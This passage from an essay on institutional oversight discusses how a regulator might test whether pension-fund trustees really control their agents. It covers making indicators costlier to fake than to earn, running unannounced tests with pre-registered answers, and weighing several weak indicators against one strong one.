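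Finally, the test should cost more to fake than to pass honestly. Suppose the fund's licence is worth 5% of its yearly budget. A written exit plan might cost 0.1% of the budget whether or not it would work, so any fund would pay for one. A rehearsal might cost 1% for a fund with a capable successor and 10% for one without, so only the first would pay for it. Expense alone isn't enough, because a consultant's certificate that cost every fund 3% would show only that they had paid.

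The most important property of an indicator is probably that a result takes more effort to fake than to earn. Random timing, outside administration and measured outcomes work largely by making faking harder in this way.

### Secret tests

Unannounced tests require some secrecy, which may seem incompatible with accountability. Trustees can reasonably ask what standard they must meet, and the public needs a way to check that the inspector is competent and fair.

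School examinations show how to reconcile the two. Pupils know the syllabus beforehand but not the questions, and afterwards anyone can read the questions and dispute the marking. The EPA's new tests worked similarly, in that the emissions limits were public but the agency wouldn't tell manufacturers what the tests were.

An inspector could likewise publish the criteria and pass mark in advance, and leave a list of the planted errors and test dates with a third party, who could later confirm that nobody had changed it. The inspector and the third party would have to communicate through channels the agents can't see. After the test, the inspector would publish everything, and the trustees could argue that a supposed flaw was a sensible choice. But agents could learn to recognise published tests, so the inspector would need new ones each time. Permanent secrecy would be much harder to justify,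 because the public would have to trust the inspector as blindly as the trustees might trust their agents.

Campbell advised evaluators to judge programmes rather than the people who run them, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. Publishing results for the board as a whole, rather than for each trustee, would reduce each trustee's motive to cheat, but it could also protect a trustee who never reads anything. The inspector could give individual results privately to whoever appoints the trustees, though this would restore some of the motive to cheat.

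### Several weak indicators or one strong one

Campbell, like many others, assumed that several imperfect indicators would reduce gaming. V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that multiple measures behave much like a single one.

Whether several indicators help depends on who can fake them. Suppose a board with only ceremonial authority has a 50% chance of passing each of five weak tests. If the results are independent, it has about a 3% chance of passing all five, so the five tests together are harder for it to pass than one strong test that it would pass 10% of the time.

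But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the agents will fake all five weak tests, because they keep the records behind them. The ceremonial board's chance of passing then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. If the agents can't fake the strong test, it is now the better choice. The five weak tests are better only if the chance that the agents fake them all is below about 7%.

The regulator should therefore use indicators that different parties would have to fake, such as the bank's payment records, complaints that members send directly to the regulator, and a rehearsal run by an outside firm, together. Disagreements between sources would also be informative. If the fund reports ten times as many overrides as last year but the bank's records show no change in its investment pattern, most of the new overrides were probably trivial.
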